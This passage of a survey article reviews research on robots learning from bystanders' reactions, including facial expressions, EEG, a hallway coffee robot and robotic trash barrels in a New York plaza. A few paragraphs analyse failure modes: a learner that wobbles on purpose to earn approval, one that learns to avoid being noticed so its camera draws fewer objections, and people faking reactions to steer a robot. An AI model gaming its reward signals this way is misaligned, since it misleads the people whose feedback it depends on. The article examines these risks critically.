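| 0.8 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 |
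| 0.2 | 0.38 |

At 0.5, the robot learns nothing from the smile. Better facial recognition software would not help, because the robot's uncertainty is about the person's interests.

More watchers help most when their attitudes are independent. Suppose p is 0.8 and three unconnected strangers smile. The robot's belief that it did well rises to 0.81, and would approach certainty as more strangers smiled. If the three are friends who either all share the goal or all find failure funny, the belief reaches only 0.76, and no number of smiling friends can push it above 0.8. A robot that treated a group of friends as independent would therefore become far too confident.

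The robot can also learn about the watcher from events it already understands. If its sensors detect that it has hit a lamp post, and a watcher with p = 0.8 smiles, the robot should lower p to 0.63. After a smile at a second failure, p falls to 0.42, and the watcher's next smile counts slightly against the action that caused it. The first stage of EMPATHIC also uses known outcomes to interpret faces, but with paid watchers. The robot would need several reactions from the same person, which it won't get if it passes them only once.

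The smile in this example is more informative than those in the Robotaxi recordings, which were barely related to good or bad events. The same arithmetic applies to a frown or to the output of a whole reaction mapping.

Because of the pandemic, Cui and colleagues ran the live test in the homes of friends, who were unpaid and did no practice drive. They suspected that both changes made the results worse, yet the agent still mostly learned. This is a little evidence that people asked to watch a taxi game may side with the taxi without being paid. But friends of the experimenters are about as well-disposed as watchers get, and all of them had agreed to watch attentively. Cui and colleagues name attention as a limitation, since people in ordinary settings are busy with their own tasks. They also warn that anyone who knows that a robot adapts to reactions could fake them, and give the example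 of a robot trying to get through a busy hospital corridor.

### Asking people what their reactions meant

Researchers can avoid assuming a shared goal by labelling each face with the person's own opinion. In *Self-Annotation Methods for Aligning Implicit and Explicit Human Feedback in Human-Robot Interaction* (Zhang, Narcomey and colleagues, 2023), 40 people sat for a small robot photographer that sometimes centred their face, sometimes told a joke and sometimes pointed its camera away from them. They then watched video of the session and rated each of the robot's actions from 1 to 7 for proficiency, social appropriateness and entertainment.

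A model trained on the faces, head movements and gaze of people watching the robot predicted proficiency ratings to within 1.16 points on average, significantly better than always guessing the mean rating. For social appropriateness and entertainment, it did not do significantly better than guessing the mean. The model also used the type of action the robot had taken, which guessing the mean does not, so some of its advantage on proficiency may not come from the reactions. The weak result on appropriateness matters more for robots in public, because bystanders have more reason to care how a robot behaves around them than how proficiently it delivers someone else's dinner.

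Zhang, Tsoi and colleagues (2023) studied a case closer to that of a robot in public. In *Predicting Human Impressions of Robot Performance During Navigation Tasks*, they predicted people's impressions of a navigating robot, again from nonverbal cues, but did not train the robot on them. *WildReward* (2026) describes a text version of the same approach for chatbots, in which reward models are trained on the attitude in a user's next message, with instructions to fall back on the quality of the chatbot's answer when the message shows no clear attitude.

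In *Leveraging Implicit Human Feedback to Better Learn from Explicit Human Feedback*, Candon (2024) proposed that a robot use people's reactions to decide when to ask for feedback. In her example, a person making pizza frowns at a robot that has started chopping peppers too soon, glances at the "bad" button and decides not to bother. The robot could respond to the frown by asking for feedback. She also suggested using reactions to judge how strongly someone means an explicit signal, so that pressing "bad" with an eye-roll would count for more than pressing it after some hesitation. She presented both ideas as research plans, without results. Asking looks more useful for a robot among strangers, because the robot can find out whether a smile was friendly or mocking, and someone who doesn't want to teach it can decline to answer.

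### Learning from brain signals and from what people do

Some newer work that trains a policy uses brain activity instead of facial expressions. Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, used electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through a cap of electrodes. When people notice a mistake, their brains produce a characteristic response called an error-related potential. A neural network estimates the probability p that a stretch of EEG contains this response, and the robot receives a reward of 1 − p. This is combined with ordinary rewards for finishing the task and penalties for collisions.

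The robot was a simulated arm that had to move a can past obstacles. In the last third of training, it succeeded 39% of the time with the brain signals, 54% of the time with a detailed, hand-designed reward, and never with only rewards for success and penalties for collisions. The brain signals were recordings of 12 people who had watched a real robot make mistakes, not the simulated arm. What the simulated arm did could affect the signals only by determining which recording the team played. The experiment makes it plausible that a policy can improve despite a noisy reading of human reactions, but it didn't test whether people would react that way to this arm.

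Other researchers use functional near-infrared spectroscopy to measure changes in blood flow at the front of the brain. *Mapping Neural Signals to Agent Performance* (2025) and *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (2025) relate these signals to how well an agent is doing, and *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* (2026) uses them to guide a robot's learning from a limited set of recordings. An error-related potential could avoid part of the problem with smiles, because someone who hopes a robot will fail may still notice that it has made a mistake. But a robot in public can't use this signal, because passers-by don't wear electrodes, and a robot that could read their brains without them would be much more worrying than one that reads their faces.

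Candon, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration*, combined explicit feedback with something any camera can record: what the person does. In their experiment a robot arm passes ingredients to a person who assembles a pizza. The person has preferences about the order of the ingredients and how many should be on the table at once, and can press one of two buttons to approve or disapprove of the robot's actions. The robot also learns from the person's own actions, on the assumption that

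P(a | s) ∝ exp(β R(s, a))

where R(s, a) is how much the person values taking action a in situation s, and β is how reliably they choose what they value. If one action is worth 1 more than another, a person with β = 1 chooses it about 2.7 times as often, and a person with β = 0.1 only 1.1 times as often. In general, the robot's estimates got worse when it assumed the wrong β.

In simulation, combining buttons and actions reduced the average error in the estimated preferences to 0.15, from 0.25 with buttons alone and 0.24 with actions alone. With 21 real people, the errors were 0.85 for the combination, 1.01 for buttons and 0.91 for actions, and the differences fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). On a more practical measure, how often the robot's actions would conflict with what the person wanted, actions alone did slightly better (33%) than the combination (36%), and buttons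 alone did worst (47%). The team calculated these results afterwards from recorded sessions, so the robot did not adapt to anyone while they were cooking.

The method no longer needs a payment, but it still assumes a kind of shared goal, in that the same preferences govern both what a person does and what they want the robot to do. That is reasonable for two partners making one pizza. But a pedestrian who steps around a delivery robot has a separate destination, so the robot can learn very little from the detour about how the delivery should go, though it may learn a good deal about where it should not have stopped.

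## Detecting a robot's mistakes from bystanders, in the laboratory and in a hallway

A robot can use people's reactions to detect that something has just gone wrong, a more modest goal than learning a whole reward function. EMPATHIC had to work out which outcomes were better than others, while an error detector only has to determine whether an error has occurred. If one has, the robot can stop, check its sensors or call a remote operator. People serve here as witnesses to the error, so in principle a stranger's startled face is as useful as a customer's.

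### Reactions recorded over webcams

Bremers, Parreira and colleagues (2023), in *The Bystander Affect Detection (BAD) Dataset for Failure Detection in HRI*, collected bystander reactions by showing people 46 short videos online. In 40 of the videos, a person or a machine failed at something, and in the other six, a task went well. The final dataset contains 2,452 webcam recordings of 54 people. Some people laughed at failures that worried others. Some started reacting before the failure because they saw it coming, and some never reacted.

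The team trained a neural network to tell from a single video frame whether the person had seen a failure. Its precision was 90 to 95% when it had trained on other frames of the same people. On people who weren't in its training data, it did no better than chance with two of the team's three methods of labelling the frames, and averaged 63.65% with the third.

In a follow-up, *A Study on Domain Generalization for Failure Detection through Human Reactions*, Parreira, Gowdru Lingaraju and colleagues (2024) recorded 29 people online and 30 in a laboratory. Accuracy was as high as 99.9% when the same people appeared in both training and testing, but only 48% for the online recordings and 55% for the laboratory ones when the test contained only new people from the same dataset.

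One likely reason is that neighbouring frames of a video are almost identical. If a program assigns frames at random to training and testing, most test frames have a near-copy in the training data, and the network can succeed by recognising the copy. The results fit this explanation. As the team increased the sampling rate of the online videos from 5 to 30 frames a second, accuracy on the same people rose from 95.4% to 99.9%, but accuracy on the laboratory recordings never reached 50%.

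### A camera worn on the neck

In *Why the face?*, Parreira, Bremers and colleagues (2025) tried a different way of recording faces. Thirty people in a laboratory watched ten videos of human failures, ten of robot failures and ten in which nothing went wrong. Each wore a neckband with two infrared cameras pointing up at the chin and cheeks, while an ordinary camera filmed them from the front. Before watching, they copied facial movements for about five minutes to calibrate the neckband. The team discarded five people's data, for reasons such as large earrings that shook in front of the cameras, and used the remaining 25.

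| What the model had to work with | Front camera | Neck cameras |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single images, people not seen in training | 51.5% | 53.0% |
| Sequences of facial measurements, people not seen in training | 60.6% | 65.8% |
| Sequences, after training on 5% of the same person's data | 78.8% | 84.7% |

About 58% of the frames showed people watching a video without an error, so a program that always answered "no error" would have been right that often. An accuracy of 65.8% is only slightly better, and the models that used single images learned nothing useful. Sequences probably work better because a reaction is a change, and a still image cannot show whether somebody has just started to smile or always looks like that.

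The jump to 84.7% required training on only 5% of one person's recordings, or about 15 seconds at 12 frames a second, although the team used roughly another minute to choose the best version of each model. But those 15 seconds were scattered at random through the session, so many test moments were only a second or two away from a training moment. A real robot would have to learn somebody's expressions on one occasion and read them on another.

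*Training Models to Detect Successive Robot Errors from Human Reactions* (Liu, Parreira and Ju, 2025) used recordings of 26 people talking to a robot that failed three times in succession. Models trained and tested on random parts of the same person's session detected errors with an average accuracy of 93.5%. When the training data included reactions to only the first error, accuracy fell to 74% in a test that included the second and third. Liu and colleagues think accuracy fell because people react differently as errors accumulate.

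For *RFM-HRI*, Batra, Pioldi and colleagues (2026) had 41 people fetch items from a robotic crash cart, a trolley of emergency drugs and equipment. A hidden person controlled the cart and made it fail in several ways. Over repeated failures, people reported less confusion and more frustration. A robot that had learned what someone looks like when confused might therefore miss the same person's frustration later.

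It may help to keep updating the robot's record of each person. *REPAIR-Bench* (Pioldi, Batra and colleagues, 2026) used the crash-cart recordings to train a model that carried a summary of a person's earlier trials into the next one. On people left out of training, the model could tell moments before a failure from moments after it with 80% accuracy, compared with 68% for a model without the summary. That gain may not be robust, because simpler ways of adding a person's history raised accuracy only to 69%, and the team used the same left-out people to decide when to stop training, which tends to inflate results.

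All this suggests that a robot reads faces best when it has already been trained on labelled recordings of the same person. That suits a household robot, or one that serves the same office every day. A delivery robot has no such recordings of the people it passes. To make them, it would have to recognise people when it met them again and learn from another source when it had made a mistake in front of them. It would also learn to read regular customers first, so their reactions would influence it more than those of passers-by, even if nobody had intended that.

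### When people notice a mistake but don't show it

Most of these studies assume that a failure produces a visible reaction. Janssens, De Bock and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes*. Forty participants each had six scripted conversations about recipes with a robot that sometimes interrupted, made irrelevant comments, or gave too much or too little information. After replying to each remark, participants pressed a button to record whether they considered it a mistake.

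No version of the team's model predicted the button presses from people's faces better than chance. Seventeen human raters, who watched 20 of the exchanges without sound, were right 56% of the time and did not agree with each other. Six of the 20 clips contained a mistake, so a rater who always answered "no mistake" would have scored 70%. The same kind of model did recognise obvious confusion in short online clips. The participants had evidently noticed many of the mistakes without showing it on their faces.

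Janssens and colleagues wonder whether the button was partly responsible, since people who can report a mistake by pressing a button have less reason to frown at it. If so, a robot that lets people give explicit feedback may get less ambient feedback. The robot also never responded to anyone's expression, which may have taught people that their expressions had no effect.

Errors in conversation are difficult to detect even for systems that can hear people as well as see them. Cao, Parreira and colleagues (2025) organised a competition, described in *ERR@HRI 2.0 Challenge*, to detect errors in 16 hours of conversation with a social robot or a voice assistant, using people's faces, head movements and speech. The organisers' baseline model, tested on 20 conversations with people it had not seen, caught 39.54% of the errors and raised 163 false alarms, or about eight per conversation. Two teams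 beat the baseline, but a delivery robot that stopped for false alarms at anything near the baseline's rate would be a nuisance.

### A coffee robot in a university hallway

People may react more visibly when a robot makes a physical mistake with something they want. For *Signal or 'Noise'*, Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026) put a coffee-making robot arm in the hallway of a university building for about three weeks. Customers ordered on a touchscreen and watched the arm load a capsule and a cup into a coffee machine, press the button and deliver the drink. Experimenters were present only to restock supplies.

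The team programmed four errors, such as leaving out the capsule, to occur at random. The robot corrected these automatically so that people got the coffee they had ordered, but it also made unplanned mistakes. Across 39 interactions, 49 people experienced 43 errors. The robot neither learned from their reactions nor responded to them. Two people later identified the reactions from video.

People reacted to 97.67% of the errors, which is all but one. A robot, however, would have to reason in the other direction, from a reaction to an error, and many of the reactions were also common when nothing had gone wrong:

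| Reaction | Share of the 43 errors | Share of the 39 interactions, outside errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Smiling | 60% | 62% |
| Leaning in | 47% | 41% |
| Physically helping the robot | 44% | 0% |
| Shocked expression | 23% | 3% |
| Grimacing | 21% | 0% |
| Recording the robot | 7% | 44% |

The two columns are not directly comparable, because people's first reaction to an error lasted about nine seconds on average and a whole interaction lasted more than five minutes. Smiles were therefore more concentrated around errors than the percentages suggest. They were still poor evidence of an error, because about 26 errors drew a smile and about 24 interactions contained at least one smile unrelated to an error. Even if each of those interactions contained only one unrelated smile, about half of all smiles were unrelated to errors.

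A much earlier laboratory study, *Exploring Implicit Human Responses to Robot Mistakes in a Learning from Demonstration* (Hayes, Moosaei and Riek, 2016), found that smiles and frowns can both be signs that a robot has made a mistake. In the study, 11 people taught a small humanoid robot the Hokey Pokey. When the robot made a mistake, they frowned about two and a half times as often as when it danced correctly, and smiled about twice as often. Three of the 11 showed almost no reaction to anything.

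In the hallway, grimaces and shocked expressions were rarer than smiles but more informative. The most useful signal may have been people reaching in to help, which accompanied 44% of errors and never happened without one. A robot can detect a hand near its gripper without analysing anyone's face, but if it relied on hands alone, it would miss more than half of its errors. Also, 39 interactions are too few to establish that people never reach in when a robot is working properly.

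### Matching a reaction to its cause

The first reaction to an error came an average of 18.81 seconds after the error became visible, with a standard deviation of 36.56 seconds, almost twice the average. Since a delay cannot be negative, some very long ones must have raised the average, and most people probably reacted faster than the average. In the Robotaxi recordings, gestures typically followed an event by about a second and a half, but those participants were alone in a room with money at stake. People used their phones at some point in 38% of the coffee robot's interactions.

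Such delays make it hard to decide which action a reaction is about. Cobot attributed feedback to its most recent action. If the coffee robot did the same, it would often penalize the wrong step. It once dropped a capsule on the floor, made the loading movements anyway, closed the machine and brewed plain water. A customer who looked up only when the water arrived would frown at the delivery, although the fault was in the robot's earlier grip on the capsule. People also kept reacting as a problem developed. The robot did not recover immediately from 22 of its errors, and in 14 of these cases people reacted again to what it did next.

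People sometimes reacted to the robot's successes too. Some who had seen it fail on an earlier visit smiled, leaned in or gave a thumbs up when it got the same step right. They were judging the robot against their expectations, like the participants who rated a virtual dog partly by comparison with its usual behaviour. A detector that treated any burst of activity as a sign of an error would have marked these improvements as errors.

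### What counts as a mistake

Some participants also mistook correct behaviour for errors. The robot gripped cups tightly to avoid dropping them, used two cups so that a full one would not be too hot to hold, and pulled hard on the capsule dispenser. A robot that learned to avoid such reactions might start serving coffee in one cup and burn people's fingers.

Other errors began when somebody tried to help. The robot couldn't recognise the help, and the helpers didn't realise they had done something wrong, so the robot got the blame. In these cases, people's reactions would have correctly indicated that something had gone wrong but misled the robot about what to change.

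Cao and colleagues partly address this problem by defining errors in two ways. An error from the system's perspective is a departure from what the designers intended, and an error from the user's perspective is a departure from what the user expected. In practice, their annotators recorded a user-perspective error when someone interrupted the robot to correct it. They found 414 system-perspective errors and 224 user-perspective errors, with some overlap.

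Robots are getting better at detecting the first sort of mistake without watching people. *Self-Refining Vision Language Model for Robotic Failure Detection and Reasoning* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that detects a robot's failures and explains them in words. It improved the detection rate by up to 30% over earlier methods. If a camera can show that there is no capsule in the gripper, the robot has little need to read bystanders' faces.

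Reactions are harder to replace when somebody objects to behaviour the robot's designers intended. A delivery robot that stops in front of a wheelchair user may be following its instructions perfectly, and the person's face could be the only sign of a problem. But customers' surprise at the second coffee cup was also an objection to intended behaviour, and in that case the designers were right. No detector can determine which of these objections should change the robot's behaviour.

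### Companions who react together

Thirteen of the coffee robot's 39 interactions involved groups of two to seven people, who produced far more information than people on their own, and also far more talk about other things:

| | Groups | People alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Errors about which someone volunteered information | 95.65% | 15% |
| Sentences per minute volunteering information | 2.81 | 0.20 |
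| Sentences per minute irrelevant to the robot or its task | 4.18 | 0.10 |

"Volunteered information" means that someone did more than say that an error had occurred, for instance by describing its result or guessing its cause. The first row corresponds to 22 of 23 errors in groups and 3 of 20 for people alone. The difference isn't surprising, since someone alone has nobody to explain the problem to. People in groups were mostly talking to each other. A robot that listened in would get about 14 times as much useful information per minute as it would from someone alone, but would have to ignore about 42 times as much irrelevant speech.

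Stiber and colleagues suggest that a robot could deal with irrelevant signals by giving more weight to reactions that several members of a group share. That works for strangers who react independently, but in the hallway study, when one member of a group reacted, others often responded and elaborated. If one friend laughs at a text message and the other two laugh along, the robot detects three matching reactions that have nothing to do with what it did.

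As an invented example, suppose a person reacts after 80% of errors and 20% of the time when there was no error. A reaction is then four times as likely if the robot made an error. If errors and non-errors were equally likely beforehand, one reaction should make the robot 80% confident that it made an error, and each additional independent reaction multiplies the odds of an error by four.

Now suppose that a companion copies the first person's reaction three times out of four and otherwise reacts independently. Once the first person has reacted,

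P(companion reacts | error) = 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.95

P(companion reacts | no error) = 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.80

The companion's reaction is only about 1.19 times as likely after an error, so it adds very little:

| People who react | Confidence if they are independent | Confidence if companions mostly copy the first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 94% | 83% |
| 3 | 98% | 85% |
| 7 | over 99.9% | 92% |

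Under these assumptions, seven companions who all react are weaker evidence than two strangers. The real rate of copying is unknown and surely varies between groups. A robot might estimate it from timing and gaze, and give more weight to someone who reacts before looking at a companion. It could also consider what information people add instead of how many of them react. For example, one customer pointed and said in Chinese that something had not come down, which the robot could not have learned from any number of people laughing.

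Giving extra weight to shared reactions would also disadvantage people who were alone, who accounted for 26 of the 39 interactions. On a pavement, it would discount the wheelchair user's grimace just because nobody else was stuck.

### Who was recorded and who was not

The coffee robot's data came only from people who had agreed to provide it. The team taped off an area around the robot and put up signs there and on the doors to the hallway to tell people they would be recorded if they stepped over the line. People then consented on the touchscreen before they ordered, and the team kept recordings only of those who completed a written consent form. The camera that detected people entering the area did not store video. When participants chatted with a passer-by, the team left the passer-by's speech out of the analysis.

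This was a careful way to get consent in a public place, which is much harder for a robot that moves around. It also meant that the study measured the reactions of customers rather than bystanders, because everyone in the dataset had walked up to the robot, agreed to be filmed and ordered a drink. They wanted their coffee, so they had a reason to watch the robot and to want it to succeed. The finding that people reacted to nearly every error therefore applies to waiting customers. Someone hurrying to a lecture might not notice or care that the robot had forgotten a capsule.

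The analysis also excluded at least eight interactions in which someone approached the robot but did not order. Some of these people may have disliked the robot, the price or the cameras, or run out of time. The webcam studies have a similar gap, because Bremers and colleagues wanted to learn about bystanders but paid participants to watch a screen.

People who object to a robot's presence or its cameras are probably the least likely to step over a taped line, so a model trained on the hallway recordings would have no examples of their reactions. If someone took a longer route through the building to avoid the robot, that would have been unusually clear ambient feedback, but the study had no way to record it.

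## Robotic trash cans in a New York plaza

The coffee robot's recordings left out people who avoided it or walked past. A study in Manhattan came closer to including them. In autumn 2022, a team from Cornell Tech sent two motorised trash barrels into Astor Place, a busy plaza with café tables, and put up no signs to explain them. The grey barrel took ordinary rubbish and the blue one took recycling. Each rode on parts from an old hoverboard and carried a 360-degree camera. *Making Sense of Robots in Public Spaces* (Bu, Fischer and Ju, 2025) analyses 274 interactions from the robots' ten hours in the plaza and interviews with 65 individuals or groups.

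In this Wizard-of-Oz study, two researchers at the edge of the seating area steered the barrels by joystick. *SSUP-HRI* (Bu and Ju, 2024), which describes the recordings, reports that the researchers hid their controllers or wore sunglasses so that people wouldn't notice what they were doing.

The recordings show how people reacted to trash barrels steered by human drivers, so they can't show what a learning robot would have learned. A learning robot tries out actions, including bad ones, and changes its policy as people respond, and people then respond to the changed robot. At Astor Place, nobody's reaction changed a policy. The drivers had instructions to behave in socially appropriate ways, so the footage probably contains fewer blunders than a learning robot would make. The drivers also had no live access to the robots' video or sound. They steered by what they could see from their seats,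 while the cameras recorded faces and remarks that they missed. A program trained to copy their decisions from the footage would be working from different information than they had.

### Calling a barrel over and sending it away

People quickly developed routines for using the barrels. The routines in *Trash in Motion* (Brown, Bu and colleagues, 2024) include ways of attracting a robot, ways for the robot to "ask" for trash, and demonstrations by people in the square. The routines had an order and were simple enough for an onlooker to copy without training. *ReStory* (Bu and Ju, 2024) summarises three of them. In a "driveby", someone ignores the robot until it passes and then tosses trash in. In "offer and release", someone holds up trash to draw the robot over. In "ask and receive", the robot stops in front of a person and waits, which pressures them to hand something over.

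*SSUP-HRI* includes counts of how people began and ended the 118 interactions that were about throwing something away:

| How it began | Number | How it ended | Number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waving or holding up an object | 47 | Walking away | 47 |
| Walking towards the robot | 37 | Looking away | 25 |
| The robot approached | 23 | Hand gesture | 16 |
| Waving empty-handed | 7 | The robot drove away | 11 |
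| Standing up | 4 | Speaking | 8 |
| | | Sitting down | 6 |
| | | Turning around | 4 |

A person who waves a sandwich wrapper at a robotic trash can almost certainly wants it to come over. Departures are harder to interpret. People walk away from robots they dislike, but most people who used these trash cans probably left because they had finished throwing away their trash. A robot that treated every departure as disapproval would count many of its successes as failures.

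Ignoring the robot is also ambiguous. *Experiences Developing Socially Acceptable Interactions for a Robotic Trash Barrel* (2015), by Yang, Mok and colleagues, describes an earlier barrel at Stanford University, also steered by a hidden person. When it bumped into a chair at one woman's table, she looked away. As it kept dragging the chair around, she picked up a newspaper and appeared to concentrate on an article. She later said she had known it was trying to get her attention. Other people ignored the barrel until it turned away, and then filmed it. The team calls this pointed ignoring "unteracting", and suspects that some people did it because they were unwilling to interact and others because they were shy.

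### Reactions to the idea of the robots

People interviewed at Astor Place mostly talked about whether the robots were a good idea, would make New Yorkers lazy or would put people out of work, rather than about their own encounter with a barrel. They wanted to know who owned the robots and who would see the footage. Some wondered if it was an art project, and a French couple who took it for a prank played along. Bu and colleagues conclude that people usually try to work out why a robot is there before they interpret its movements, and that their answer affects how they treat it.

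In one session at Stanford, the driver made the barrel bump into obstacles on purpose. Seven of the groups it met had trash. Five thought the robot was autonomous and gave it their trash, while the two that thought somebody was controlling it blamed the bumping on malice and kept theirs. Seven groups is a very small sample, but the result suggests that people can react differently to the same movement depending on who they think is behind it.

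This is a problem for a robot that attributes every reaction to its last movement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one person in five objects to the camera and scowls on noticing the robot, whatever it is doing, and that nobody else scowls. If people always noticed the robot, every movement would get the same share of scowls, and the robot's ranking of its movements would not change. But people are more likely to notice a robot that drives up to their table than one that passes behind them. If 90 out of 100 people notice it driving up and 30 out of 100 notice it passing behind, driving up gets 18 scowls and passing behind gets 6.

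Driving up to a table now looks three times as bad, although nobody minded it, so the robot would learn to stay behind people. Scowls would fall by two thirds, but the camera would keep filming and fewer people would know it was filming.

A better-designed learner could count only people who had looked at the robot. The scowl rate would then be 20% in both cases, so the learner would have no reason to favor moving around unnoticed. But it still couldn't identify the camera as the cause of the scowls, and it couldn't respond to that cause anyway, because the barrel can only roll, turn and stop, and the decision to remove the camera is the operator's.

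### A demonstration for a stranger

At one point the grey barrel got stuck and the blue one bumped it free. A girl, who had just asked a man about the owner of the trash cans and learned nothing, wondered aloud whether the barrels were fighting. Then a woman who had used a barrel before walked up with some trash. She told the girl what the robot was and asked the grey barrel if she could put her trash in. When it approached, she took that as a yes. She threw the trash away, thanked the barrel at some length, and told it to stop hitting its friend.

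A learning robot with a microphone would have recorded laughter and praise just after it moved towards her, and concluded that approaching her was a very good choice. It would also have recorded a rebuke for the bump, although the bump was a rescue. The rebuke went to the wrong robot, since the grey barrel was the one that had been stuck.

Bu and colleagues interpret the scene as a lesson for the girl. In her earlier encounter, the woman had talked to the robot without waiting for it to confirm anything. This time she narrated each step and looked to the robot for an answer. She also told the interviewer that she liked the idea because New Yorkers sometimes leave trash on tables. She spoke to the robot largely for the girl's benefit, and some of her enthusiasm was probably for the scheme as a whole. But she never said she was demonstrating, and her thanks may also have been sincere. A learning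 robot would be safer recording only that trash had gone into the barrel, which it could detect without interpreting her tone.

People also taught each other at Stanford. A mother showed her five-year-old son how to throw trash into the barrel, then held his hands while he did it. Over the next half hour he came back alone four times, waving trash in front of the cameras and slowly pulling it back to make the robot follow.

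Lessons like these can make people's signals more uniform and so easier for a robot to recognise. They also mean that strangers' reactions are not independent, even when the strangers never speak. If ten people wave wrappers at a barrel because they saw one woman do it, the robot has mostly learned how she thinks it works.

### Wobbling that people took for an answer

The barrels wobbled on bumpy ground, and people who had just asked one a question sometimes took the wobble as a "yes". One girl took a shake as a "no" instead. After she threw her trash in, a technical problem delayed the robot's reaction. When it shook a little as it prepared to leave, she asked, "No?"

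Nobody had commanded the wobbles. If someone smiled after one, a learning system that attributes each reaction to its last command would reward that command, such as rolling forward. The girl's doubt would likewise count against an unrelated command. Unlike the woman with her lesson, the people in these encounters were reacting to the robot, but they mistook its wobbles for answers.

Worse, a learner that could sense its own wobbling might start wobbling on purpose whenever someone spoke to it. People would be pleased because they thought it had understood them, so the wobbling would earn more reward even though the robot understood no more than before. Results from Stanford suggest that people respond to such movements. In a session where the barrel turned to face people and wiggled, 21 of 22 groups interacted with it, compared with 14 of 20 in a session where it did neither. One man was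 delighted that it seemed to be wagging its tail.

People can also form a false belief by testing the robot. Gothamist's *These 'trash bots' have been helping keep Brooklyn's Albee Square clean* describes a woman at a later deployment who wondered whether a barrel could sense her. She put an object in front of it, and when it moved, she concluded that it could. But a member of the research team was steering it from a table in the plaza.

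### The man who wanted to know who was responsible

One man swore when he saw the grey barrel robot, followed it, and pointed it out to pedestrians while asking who was doing this. After one of them said "I love them", he walked up to the robot and pulled it over. He walked off, then stopped to look back.

A robot that learned from people's reactions would have recorded a person approaching, a hand on its side and a fall. If it attached a large penalty to its last movement, it might have learned not to drive along that part of the plaza, or not to let people come close. Neither lesson would have addressed the man's complaint. He had spent the encounter looking for whoever was in charge and could find only the robot, while the people controlling it sat in the same plaza and concealed their role.

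Bu and colleagues assume that he associated the robots with surveillance, but the motor drowned out most of what he said, so his motive is uncertain. The pedestrian's remark may also have provoked him. Still, his question about responsibility suggests that he was probably angry at the operator. He doesn't seem to have been trying to teach the robot anything, or to stop it from collecting trash, as some people who attack robots do.

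It makes sense to report a reaction like this to the operator instead of turning it into a reward. It would also help to give people someone to complain to. Bu and colleagues recommend signs or symbols that explain who owns a robot, what it is for and what happens to its footage. If people could take their objections to the owner, a larger share of the remaining reactions might be about the robot's behaviour, though some people would surely still glare at the robot.

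### Cameras and consent

Fourteen people raised privacy concerns in the interviews. One called the robot "a little surveillance-y", and another described the camera as intrusive and perhaps non-consensual. Concern was probably more widespread, because people who disliked the robots usually left or refused to be interviewed. The same bias affects *(Almost) everyone likes a helpful trash robot* (Waldron, 2023), a Cornell news article which reported that most people welcomed the robots and a minority found them creepy.

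The team put up no flyers, because they wanted people to behave naturally. A researcher asked for spoken permission to use the video only after someone had used a barrel. The university's ethics board had waived the usual requirements because it judged that the study posed minimal risk and wasn't practicable otherwise. The team did not seek permission from passers-by who were involved only incidentally.

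Researchers who ask for consent after filming can still leave out the footage of anyone who refuses. A robot that learned continuously would already have changed its policy by then, and removing one person's influence from that policy would be much harder.

People can cover a robot's camera for different reasons, although doing so looks like an objection. At Astor Place, some people did it to see how the robot would respond. At Stanford, two people did it because they were uncomfortable, and then left. A robot learning from these reactions would have had trouble telling the two motives apart, especially since it couldn't see through the covered camera.

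### Training models on the recordings

Researchers have begun to use the Astor Place footage to train models that predict what people will do rather than judge how they feel. In *HUI360*, Lorenzo-Louis, Amadio and colleagues (2026) labelled these recordings and those from the later Brooklyn deployment. They trained models on the Astor Place recordings to predict, from about two seconds of a person's position and posture, whether that person would interact with a barrel a second later, then tested the models on the Brooklyn recordings.

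Given one person who went on to interact and one who didn't, the best model ranked the first higher 88% of the time. It was still far from reliable in use because the vast majority of people never interacted. Its average precision was only 0.24, which is roughly the share of its predicted interactions that were correct, averaged over stricter and looser thresholds.

The models learned a narrow definition of interaction. Lorenzo-Louis and colleagues counted physical interactions, such as putting trash in a barrel, but left out staring, curiosity and amusement because it is hard to say objectively when those begin. This makes the labels consistent, but they don't record whether people approved, since pulling a barrel over involves contact just as throwing away a wrapper does.

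Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Fixed-Reference Pose Residuals*, tested whether such predictions carry over between the trash barrels and a different robot, which stood still and offered people food and stickers. Neural networks that used people's position and apparent size caught at most 17% of the interactions at the other site when they kept the alarm threshold from their training site. For the barrels, ranking people by how large they appeared in the image worked better than any of the trained models. Facing the camera was related to interaction in a similar way at both sites, but the relationship with the up-or-down tilt of a person's head was reversed, perhaps partly because the cameras were at different heights. A robot trained in one place could therefore misread the same posture in another.

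A different approach is to use a model that already has some general knowledge of how people behave. In *Using Vision-Language Models as Proxies for Social Intelligence in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bu, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2025), a hidden researcher drove a similar barrel around a university café, this time with flyers at the entrances. The driver approached people who seemed busy or uninterested as well as those who seemed willing, so that the recordings would include refusals. Of 106 approaches, 42 ended with someone throwing trash into the barrel.

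The team later gave clips from two of the five days to a vision-language model, a program that interprets video and answers in words. The model had to choose whether the robot should approach, leave or keep probing for a clearer signal. In 108 clips selected because someone had apparently glanced at the robot, an expert who had also helped label the data judged up to 74% of the model's choices correct, but only 60% of its descriptions of what people did. The model did not learn from anyone's reaction, and its task was fairly easy, since people who want a trash can to come over or go away usually try to make that clear. It would have been much harder to tell from a few seconds of video whether they wanted a camera driving around the café at all.

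## Delivery robots on pavements

Unlike the trash barrel robots at Astor Place, which anyone with something to throw away could use, a delivery robot is no use to most of the people it passes, because it is carrying somebody else's order. Its customer is usually out of sight until the end of the trip, so nearly all the ambient feedback it could collect comes from people it isn't serving. This makes delivery the hardest ordinary case for a robot that learns from reactions, even when nobody is trying to mislead it.

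*Encountering Autonomous Robots on Public Streets* (Pelikan, Reeves and Cantarutti, 2023) draws on about 12 hours of video of Starship's robots in Milton Keynes and Northampton, filmed on three days between August 2022 and March 2023. Pelikan also spent a week observing the robots in Tallinn. The researchers placed some orders themselves so they could follow a robot from the shop to the customer. In one recording, a robot took about 13 minutes to bring them a coffee, and they needed less than two minutes to unlock it, take out the drink and send it away. For the rest of the trip, an ordinary customer would have seen the robot only in a phone app.

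### Making way

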